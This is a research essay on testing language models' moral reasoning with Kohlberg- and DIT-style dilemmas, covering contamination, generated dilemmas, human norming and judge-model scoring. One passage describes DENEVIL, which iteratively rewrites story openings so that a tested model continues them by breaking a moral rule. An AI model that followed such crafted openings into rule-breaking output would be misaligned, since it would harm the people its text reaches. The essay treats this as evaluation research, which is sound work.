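Asking a language model for new stories is quicker than writing them, but the results depend heavily on the material it is given. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) built the UniMoral dataset to study moral reasoning in six languages. They began with 18 scenarios attributed to the Moral Judgment Interview, the DIT and Lind's Moral Competence Test, and dropped two as repetitive. The remaining 16 include the Heinz dilemma. The Moral Judgment Interview is also listed as the source of the trolley problem and the prisoner's dilemma, which are much better known from philosophy and game theory.

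The researchers then had Llama 3.1 70B write a scenario for each combination of a seed story and one of nine influences on moral decisions, such as emotions, relationships or legality. They asked for scenarios "similar to" the seed that would raise a similar dilemma. This produced 144 scenarios, nine for each of the 16 seeds, including Heinz. One seed is about a police officer who must enforce a law he thinks unjust, and one of the generated scenarios is about Kevin, a police officer who has to arrest his cousin on evidence he finds weak.

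This becomes a problem if a later researcher treats the 144 scenarios as unseen. Their wording was new in 2025, but the model that wrote them was told to stay close to stories that other models very probably know. This closeness is not a flaw for UniMoral's own purpose, which was to collect people's responses to psychologically grounded dilemmas and compare them across languages. UniMoral also contains 200 dilemmas from Reddit, which avoid the old plots but have the problems of forum posts.

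Literature is another source of inherited plots. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes 185 dilemmas extracted from old novels, the largest share from *Les Misérables*, whose hero goes to prison for stealing bread. The project uses the dilemmas to train models, so familiarity does little harm there. Its quality check, which uses a logic program called Z3 to test whether the duties in a story exclude each other, would also be useful for tests. Of the dilemmas, 156 passed. A story in which the hero could easily satisfy both duties, such as a version of the Heinz dilemma in which Heinz has $5,000 in the bank, should fail.

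Dilemmas are less closely tied to existing plots when they are written from a grid of categories instead of a story. For the cases in their follow-up study, Kilov and colleagues crossed types of moral concern with social domains, ordered from close relationships to distant ones. A generator then has to write dilemmas for combinations that have no famous example. It still draws on what it learned in training, so the grid widens the range of stories but doesn't guarantee that any of them is unfamiliar.

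### Templates built from causes

Templates give researchers more control over the facts. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, started from causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each of their stories has an action, a harm and a good outcome, and the graph varies three things:

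- **Means or side effect.** If the harm is a means, the arrows form a chain from the action to the harm to the good outcome. If it is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good outcome.
- **Avoidable or unavoidable.** In the unavoidable version, the graph has an outside cause that would produce the harm whatever the character did.
- **Action or omission.** The character either performs the harmful action or fails to stop someone else from performing it.

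These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each story. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 stories, and software assembled them into 400 test items. In one story, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, but residents will be unable to use it for a while. In the unavoidable version, a city construction order would close the park anyway. In the omission version, Noor's colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not stop it.

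Fränken and colleagues first had 80 people rate the harms and benefits in ten of the stories, to check that mild harms went with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones. Another 100 people then rated the mild versions on how permissible the character's conduct was and whether the character intended the harm. The table shows how each change affected these ratings, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

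| Change | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means instead of side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable instead of unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action instead of omission | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As predicted, people judged conduct more harshly when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable. The researchers also expected people to judge actions more harshly than omissions, but the paper reports no credible effect, although its interval for permissibility excludes zero in the opposite direction from the prediction. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed much the same pattern as people on the same ten stories, and their ratings correlated positively with people's. When asked about intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

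All the effects on people were small. Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers assumed facts the stories left out, for instance that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't. The Noor story has another weakness. It presents closing the park as a means to better facilities, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities, whereas the large man's body stops the trolley in the footbridge dilemma. A story can therefore follow the template and include the word "means" even when the harm it describes isn't a means. GPT-4 also confused means with side effects when it wrote both in one reply, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage.

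The method helps protect against recall because remembering one story about a park does not reveal how the answer should change across eight versions, and researchers can replace the 50 stories with new ones. But GPT-4 both wrote the stories and took the test. The principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect is also common in writing about the trolley problem, so a model could apply it to Noor's story from textbook knowledge. And the stories that people judged involve mild harms, such as a closed park, which are unlikely to draw out the range of reasons that Kohlberg's stages describe.

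### Real cases, rewritten and filtered

Forum posts supply detail that a template lacks. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Giuseppe Russo and three colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 in which Reddit users asked whether they had behaved badly. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post as a neutral dilemma, without the forum's slang and format. The researchers then asked the same model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from that forum. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never identified.

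The filter probably detects a familiar type of quarrel rather than memory of particular posts. The researchers chose posts from after the cut-off of GPT's training data, so GPT-4o-mini should not have memorized them, yet it linked almost 93% of the retellings to the forum. Removing such cases makes a model less likely to copy the forum's usual judgments, but it also removes the most typical everyday disputes. A study could report how the discarded cases differ from the rest in topic and in how far people agreed about them. It could also run the filter on dilemmas from other sources to measure how often the model names the forum by mistake.

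Passing three checks is also limited evidence that the model doesn't recognise a retelling. A retelling that the model identifies half the time still has a 0.5³ = 12.5% chance of passing all three. The result applies only to GPT-4o-mini, one of the ten models that took the test. A larger model might recognise many of the 1,618 retellings.

Forum posts are useful because they come with people's opinions, 51,776 of them in the final set. But those people read the original posts, while the models read the retellings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling such posts can change models' verdicts, so some of the disagreement between people and models may come from the rewriting. Researchers could measure how much by having new participants judge a sample of the retellings.

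### Items generated during the test

Snoswell and colleagues welcome three projects, including the causal templates, for generating dilemmas at test time. The other two produce items that can only loosely be called dilemmas.

*DENEVIL* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2023) generates story openings designed to lead a model to break a moral rule, such as one against discriminating by nationality. ChatGPT writes a scene in which someone breaks the rule and splits it into an opening and an ending. The tested model then writes its own rule-breaking endings, and an algorithm rewrites the opening to make such endings more likely. After a few rounds, the model continues the final opening without any instruction to break the rule, and a classifier checks whether the continuation breaks it. The method sensibly tests what a model writes rather than whether it can identify what is right, but it doesn't show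 how a model would weigh a life against property. Duan and colleagues also used ChatGPT to build a set of 2,397 prompts for comparing 27 models, but such a set is as fixed as any other once it is public.

Tailoring the items creates a further difficulty, because models that take different tests cannot be compared by their raw scores. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, deal with this by estimating how hard each item is. They use a standard formula from educational testing:

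P(acceptable answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−c(a − b)))

Here a is the model's level, b is the item's difficulty, and c is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. If c is 2, a model at level 1 gives an acceptable answer to an item of difficulty 1 half the time, and to an item of difficulty 2 about 12% of the time. After each round, the system updates its estimate of the model's level and uses a generator to write items with a difficulty near that level. About 150 items are enough to estimate the model's level.

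Jiang and colleagues trained the generator on 15,000 items about social bias, ethics and toxic language from 12 public datasets. They report that the generated items overlap very little with the training items. But the generated items are short. In one, a masked man doesn't care whom he kills, and the model has to say which virtue or vice he shows. A model hardly needs to have seen that item before to answer it.

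Their comparison suggests that generating new items added little accuracy. They measured how well scores agreed with safety leaderboards and with results on unseen items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full system averaged 0.875, and a version that only selected existing items averaged 0.859. On unseen items of a different kind from the training data, the version without generation did better, at 0.834 against 0.793. The main reason to generate items is therefore to keep them out of training data.

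Generated test items are harder to check in ethics than in puzzles. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) criticises earlier systems for producing output that is hard to verify, and offers abstract puzzles whose answers a program can confirm. A program cannot check in the same way whether a consideration belongs to stage 5. *Raising the Bar* bases difficulty on the responses of eight language models, so a "hard" item is one that models get wrong. A developmental test would need data on which items people find hard at each stage, and no such data exist for a story written seconds before the test.

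### Keeping a new story unseen

The simplest way to keep dilemmas out of training data is to keep them private, which works best before the results come out. The new stories used by Kilov and colleagues were protected this way up to the time of the test, but the four dilemmas by Tanmay and colleagues lost this protection when they were published. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes private benchmarking, in which the items stay confidential permanently and only the results are published.

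Robinson and Burden (2025) object in *Framing the Game* that keeping test items private is expensive, because the test's creators have to run every evaluation themselves, and that outsiders can no longer see how the evaluation works. The second objection is serious for moral dilemmas, because readers can question the stage assigned to an item only if they can read it. The creators could publish and replace a few stories after each round, which would let critics inspect the writing and labelling while the rest stayed private.

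A story also becomes less secret as researchers use it. A closed model runs on its owner's computers, so every test gives the company a copy of the story. The company's terms and the customer's settings determine whether it may store the text or train on it, and the researcher usually can't verify whether it does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that guaranteed-unseen data becomes more fragile over time, and lists encryption and canary strings among the alternatives. A canary string is a unique marker placed in a file so that developers can find the file and exclude it from training. It works only if they look for it, and it doesn't protect a story pasted into a prompt without the marker.

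Researchers can limit how much of a test they disclose by sending a closed model the story without the scoring guide. In a DIT-style test, they have to reveal the 12 considerations, but not which stage each one represents. Using a commercial judge model would undo this precaution, because the judge receives the story, the answer and the scoring guide together. Researchers can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on their own machine.

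They can also measure leakage. Suppose a team writes 240 stories and randomly assigns half to immediate use and half to a reserve that no company's model sees. A year later, the team gives both halves to a new model. Because the split was random, the halves should be about equally hard:

leakage effect = score on used stories − score on reserved stories

If the model gave postconventional answers to 70% of the used stories and 58% of the reserved ones, the 12-point gap would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. With 20 stories in each half, the margin of error would be about 30 points, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

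## Scoring and norming new dilemmas as a measure of development

If a model gets a P-score of 50 on a new set of dilemmas in the DIT's format, and nobody else has taken the set, the score is weak evidence of the model's moral development. Nobody knows how hard the new stories are, so 50 could be typical of graduate students or of fourteen-year-olds. The score also depends on the stage that the writers assigned to each consideration, and those assignments may be wrong. New stories reduce the problem of recall, but they lack the decades of human data used to interpret scores on the old ones.

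Supplying that data is called norming. Researchers give the test to a defined group of people and compare later scores with theirs.

### How psychologists replaced the old stories

A new story for the Moral Judgment Interview needs its own specimen arguments at each stage, since a scorer cannot match an argument about Marta's search balloon to a specimen argument about a drug. The interview's three equivalent forms needed scoring material for different stories for the same reason. Elm and Weber describe a small extension of the interview, in which James Weber wrote two business dilemmas for managers to answer alongside the Heinz dilemma and shortened part of the 17-step scoring procedure. His scores correlated highly with those from the full method, though the business stories themselves still needed checking.

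The DIT is a closer precedent, because its developers replaced Heinz and then compared the old and new tests. In *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) modelled each new story on an old one. For example, a reporter with a damaging story about a political candidate replaced the neighbour who recognises an escaped prisoner. Two hundred people at four levels of education took both versions. Most took them in random order, and the order made no significant difference to the scores.

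| Level of education | DIT-1, average P-score | DIT-2, average N2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade (age 14 to 15) | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| First year of college | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Last year of college | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate or professional school | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.71, and at 0.79 when the researchers used the newer N2 index for both. That is about as high as the correlation when people take DIT-1 twice. Rest and colleagues found the rewriting "surprisingly straightforward and swift" and concluded that new material could reproduce anything special about Kohlberg's dilemmas. Their result suggests that tests of language models could use new dilemmas instead of Heinz.

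But a high correlation does not show that two tests are equally hard. It would be just as high if everyone scored 15 points lower on the new test. The averages in the table can't be used to compare difficulty either, because the researchers rescaled N2 to have the same mean and spread as the P-score. Comparing a model's scores on old and new dilemmas requires people's scores on both sets, calculated in the same way.

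Norms also depend on who took the test. The final-year students in this sample averaged about 34 on DIT-1, while Tanmay and colleagues give 40 to 46 as typical of college students. A model that scored 40 would be well above this sample's average but at the bottom of the typical college range.

A new set also needs several stories, because a single dilemma may be a useful probe but is a poor measure of moral development. Internal consistency measures how similarly the stories in a test rank the people who take it, on a scale from about 0 to 1. It was 0.76 for the six stories of DIT-1, 0.81 for the five of DIT-2, and 0.90 for all 11 together. By the standard formula for estimating the reliability of a shortened test, a single story would have a reliability of only about 0.35 to 0.46.

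The evidence for the DIT includes differences by education, gains over time and the effects of teaching. DIT-1 scores also correlate above 0.60 with tests of how well people understand moral arguments, and a review found significant links with 32 of 47 measures of behaviour, such as helping others. DIT-2's developers did not repeat all this work. They checked the new test's internal consistency and its relationship to education, opinions on public policy and DIT-1 scores. The writers of a new set of dilemmas could take the same shortcut by giving it to a few hundred people together with DIT-2.

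A new test can inherit only so much this way. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Behavioral DIT (bDIT)* page, scores on that shortened test correlate very strongly with DIT-1 scores, but it cannot completely replace the original. All the evidence also concerns people, so even if P-scores predict helpful behaviour in students, they may not predict anything about how a model behaves.

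The stage labels on new considerations need a separate check. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of Kohlberg's stages by moral sophistication. Their rankings supported the order the theory predicts. Researchers could ask people to sort the new considerations the same way, and rewrite any supposed stage 5 item that readers consistently place below the stage 4 ones. People might sort by how lofty the wording sounds, so the set should include some meaningless statements in lofty language to detect this.

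The rule for discarding careless answers can distort the norms by removing far more people from some groups than from others. DIT-1's original checks removed 58% of the ninth graders in the 1999 sample but only 8% of the graduate students. The newer checks, which the developers had tested on deliberately bogus answer sheets, removed 11% of the ninth graders.

### Separating familiarity from difficulty

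Researchers could use the same human data to estimate how much familiarity helps a model. They would give canonical dilemmas and matched ones to the model, and also to people who do not know the canonical stories. Suppose the people average 45 on the canonical set and 42 on the matched set, while the model averages 70 and 50. The people's drop suggests that the matched set is three points harder. The model's drop is much larger:

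excess drop = (70 − 50) − (45 − 42) = 17 points

Attributing those 17 points to familiarity assumes that the human participants don't know the canonical stories. Such people may be hard to find on a campus. Half of the participants in the DIT-2 study came from psychology classes, where Heinz is a standard example. If some participants know the story, part of their drop is due to familiarity, and 17 points is too low an estimate of the effect. Researchers can ask participants at the end whether they recognised any of the stories. The estimate will also be too low if the model recognises the matched dilemmas.

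The assumption most likely to fail is that the matched set is harder for the model by the same three points as for people. Elm and Weber use "story pull" for the effect in which people reason at different levels depending on their experience with the situation in the story. Models have no such experience, so changing the setting may affect them differently. The size of the drop may also depend on where a respondent starts. If people who average 70 on the canonical set dropped by 10 points, the excess would be 10 instead of 17. A high-scoring comparison group would be better, but people who score 70 are likely to have spent years in higher education, and many will have read the Heinz dilemma there. Testing models that show little recall of the canonical stories would be another check. If they also drop by about 20 points, the new set is probably just harder for models.

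The scoring must also be the same for both sets, and scorers should not know which answers came from the model. Even then, the 17-point difference would understate the effect of contamination, because knowledge of the scoring helps on both sets and largely cancels out in the subtraction. Much of the model's 50 on the matched dilemmas could still come from that knowledge.

The number of dilemmas needed depends on how much the excess varies from one matched pair to the next. A standard deviation of 25 points is a reasonable guess, because randomly pairing GPT-4's scores on the published and new dilemmas used by Tanmay and colleagues would give roughly that. Good matching should reduce it. At 25 points, the 95% margins of error are as follows.

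| Matched pairs | Margin of error | Could an excess of 17 be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±26 points | Easily |
| 12 | ±16 points | Just excluded |
| 24 | ±11 points | Unlikely |
| 48 | ±7 points | Very unlikely |

A study would need about 20 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 17 points. Recruiting people is less of an obstacle. If their scores vary as much as on DIT-1 and correlate at 0.7 between the two sets, 100 people are enough to measure how much human scores drop on a given set to within about three points.

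Asking the model the same questions many times is no substitute for adding more dilemmas. Suppose the model's excess on a given pair varies by 15 points from run to run. With 12 pairs, going from one run to 100 reduces the standard error only from 8.4 points to 7.2. Using 24 pairs with one run each reduces it to 6.0.

A hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to 100 respondents, because the runs all come from one set of trained parameters, while the respondents have had different upbringings and schooling. The runs show how much that model's answers vary, but nothing about models in general. Kasat and colleagues tested the effect of model size on 234 observations from 13 models, treating the observations as independent. For a question about size, the number of models matters more than the number of observations, and 13 is a small sample, especially as several of the models come from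 the same developers.

### What a judge model may be rewarding

A DIT-style test can be scored with arithmetic once each item has been assigned a stage. Free-text answers have to be interpreted, and recent studies have used a judge model to do this. This creates a second route for contamination, because the judge was very probably trained on the same descriptions of Kohlberg's stages as the model it scores. Even on a new dilemma, the tested model can write what textbooks say a stage 5 person would say, and the judge can recognise it as stage 5 although the answer barely engages with the story.

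Kasat and colleagues used three judges, which gave these results:

| Judge | Mean stage | Standard deviation | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.42 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.47 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 | 5.35 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

The paper treats the similar means as evidence that the scoring is reliable, but two judges can have the same mean and disagree about every answer. For example, if one judge scores four answers 5, 6, 5 and 6 and the other scores them 6, 5, 6 and 5, both average 5.5. Even agreement on each answer would not show that the scores were correct, because the judges may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

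The judges were more confident about answers at stages 5 and 6 (0.87 on average) than about those at stages 3 and 4 (0.71). Kasat and colleagues conclude that the scoring is most reliable where they use it most. But a judge that went by vocabulary would also be most confident about answers full of words typical of the high stages, so this confidence doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The researchers did not compare any of the scores with human ones. They argue that a uniform upward bias in the judges could not explain the high intraclass correlation. That is true, but the correlation cannot rule out such a bias either, because adding half a stage to every score would leave it unchanged.

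Style may have affected the scores. A model's mean stage correlated with the semantic density of its answers (0.61) and the complexity of its sentences (0.55). Models with denser prose reached stage 6 in more than 40% of their answers, compared with fewer than 10% for the others. Kasat and colleagues interpret this as larger models adding rhetorical richness rather than deeper moral thought. The judges may simply have given higher stages to dense, complicated writing.

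There appears to be no published comparison of automated and human scoring of Kohlberg interviews. The closest substitute uses Robert Kegan's theory of the stages in how people make sense of themselves and others. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) wrote a test in which respondents complete 20 sentences, such as one beginning "When a promise is broken". They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer in the voice of 23 profiles with known stages. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Gemini identified the intended stage of all 138 sets of answers. Human raters with some training in the theory scored a sample of 46 sets. They matched the intended stage exactly in only 65% of them, but were never more than half a stage off.

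The models evidently detected something in the text that the human raters missed. One plausible explanation is that the model that wrote the answers and the models that judged them had learned the same textbook version of how each stage sounds. If so, near-perfect accuracy on model-written text is weak evidence of accuracy on other text.

The researchers then tested 83 people. Exact agreement between the automated and human ratings fell to 46%, and 83% of the automated ratings were within half a stage of the human ones. At least two of the three human raters agreed on 75 of the people, and they placed 63 of those at stage 3, 3/4 or 4, so a judge that answered "3/4" every time would have been within half a stage for 84% of them. The human raters were unanimous on only 23 people, so some of the disagreement came from material that was hard to rate. The automated ratings were slightly lower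 than the human ones on average, at 3.44 against 3.62, which is evidence that judge models do not always inflate scores. But people wrote these answers, and people are less likely than models to write like a textbook.

### Three checks on a judge

Before relying on a judge, researchers should have trained people score a sample of the answers without knowing the judge's score or whether a person or a model wrote each one. The sample should include plenty of answers from lower stages. When 86% of answers are postconventional, as in Kasat and colleagues' study, a judge that called everything postconventional would agree with a perfect scorer 86% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

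κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The lazy judge would have a kappa of 0. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got a similar result when two people checked whether their edits had changed the intended feature of a story. They agreed in 98% of cases, but kappa was 0.00 because one answered yes to all 100 and the other to 98.

Agreement between human raters is a realistic target for a model judge. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, kappa was 0.59 between people who classified moral verdicts, and 0.41 on average between people and a model. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports values of 0.45 to 0.64 between experts who rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and a model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. A model that judges moral stages might do equally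 well, but results on other tasks don't show that it would.

The other two checks use answers written to separate words from reasons. One kind attaches principled vocabulary to a self-interested reason: "Heinz should uphold human dignity and the social contract, because people will then owe him favours." The other gives a principled reason in plain words: "He should take it. None of us would agree to a rule that let us die over money if we might be the sick one." Human scorers would first confirm the stages. Researchers would then add two ordinary kinds of answer, in which the words and the reasons match, and give all four to the judge. Invented results might look like this:

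| Wording | Self-interested reason (stage 2) | Principled reason (stage 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Principled vocabulary | 3.9 | 5.4 |

vocabulary effect = ½ × [(3.9 − 2.1) + (5.4 − 4.2)] = 1.5 stages

The effect of the reasons, calculated the same way across the rows, is 1.8 stages. This judge's scores depend on the reasons, but almost as much on the wording, so they could not separate a principled tone from principled reasoning. A good judge would have a vocabulary effect close to zero. The answers should be similar in length and about a new story, so that the judge cannot rely on memorized examples or favor long replies.

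Clearer scoring instructions may help. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a rubric under which scorers compare people's moral answers with a reference answer and must not reward or penalise fluency or modern vocabulary. The study also limited participants' answers to five words more than the reference. Before the study began, three human raters tried the rubric on 60 simulated answers. They agreed exactly on 58%, and six written rules then raised exact agreement on the disputed answers to 73%. A judge model may not follow an instruction to ignore vocabulary, so researchers would still need to measure whether vocabulary affects its scores.

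### Development during training

A single score for a finished model can't show an order of stages, even if the test is well normed and fairly scored. Training is the closest thing a model has to growing up. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a researcher could give each one the same unseen dilemmas. If the theory applied to models, reasons from stages 2, 3 and 4 would each dominate in turn before stage 5 did. If scores instead jumped to stage 5 when preference training began, a learned tone would be a more likely explanation than moral development.

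Early checkpoints would be hard to test, because a model that can't yet follow the instructions will score badly whatever its moral reasoning. Researchers would need a comparison task with the same format and no moral content. If a model did move through the stages in order, it might have learned stage 3 reasons before stage 5 reasons because the stage 3 reasons are simpler or more common in its training data. Researchers could train copies of a small model on the same texts in different orders. If the sequence of stages changed with the order of the texts, it would be a product of the data.

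No study appears to have followed moral stages across checkpoints. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to addressing when moral distinctions appear. It compares seven models before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests. Before this training, all seven already had internal patterns that distinguished language about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the training changed some of these patterns. Some of the distinctions may be weak, since the threshold was only 0.55, where chance is 0.5. The result suggests that preference training does not create a model's moral distinctions from nothing. But two points in training are too few to reveal a sequence of stages, and a model can distinguish talk of fairness from talk of loyalty without reasoning well about either.

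*Consistency Is Not Validity* compares models before and after training on moral arguments they had scored themselves. The training made them more decisive but more pliable. A checkpoint study that measured only whether verdicts stayed the same when the options were swapped could therefore make greater firmness look like better judgment. The project also tracked 101 features of writing style between the first and second passes through the training data. A study of stages should do the same, in case a judge is reacting to a change in style.

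Comparisons between different models are easier to find. When Xiao and colleagues gave their sentence-completion test to 29 models, newer ones tended to get higher ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo was at stage 2, and most current leading models were between stages 4 and 4/5. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did all the rating, with no human check, and newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and preference training. Kasat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between model size and stage, but their table gives no size for six of the 13 models. Both results share a weakness with Kohlberg's first comparison of children of different ages, because they compare different subjects instead of following the same ones over time.

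A score can also rise without any training. *EMNLP* (2025), a study of models in the role of teachers, reports that turning on Qwen3-235B's reasoning mode raised its moral stage score from 2.68 to 2.81. A study that compares checkpoints would therefore have to keep such settings fixed.
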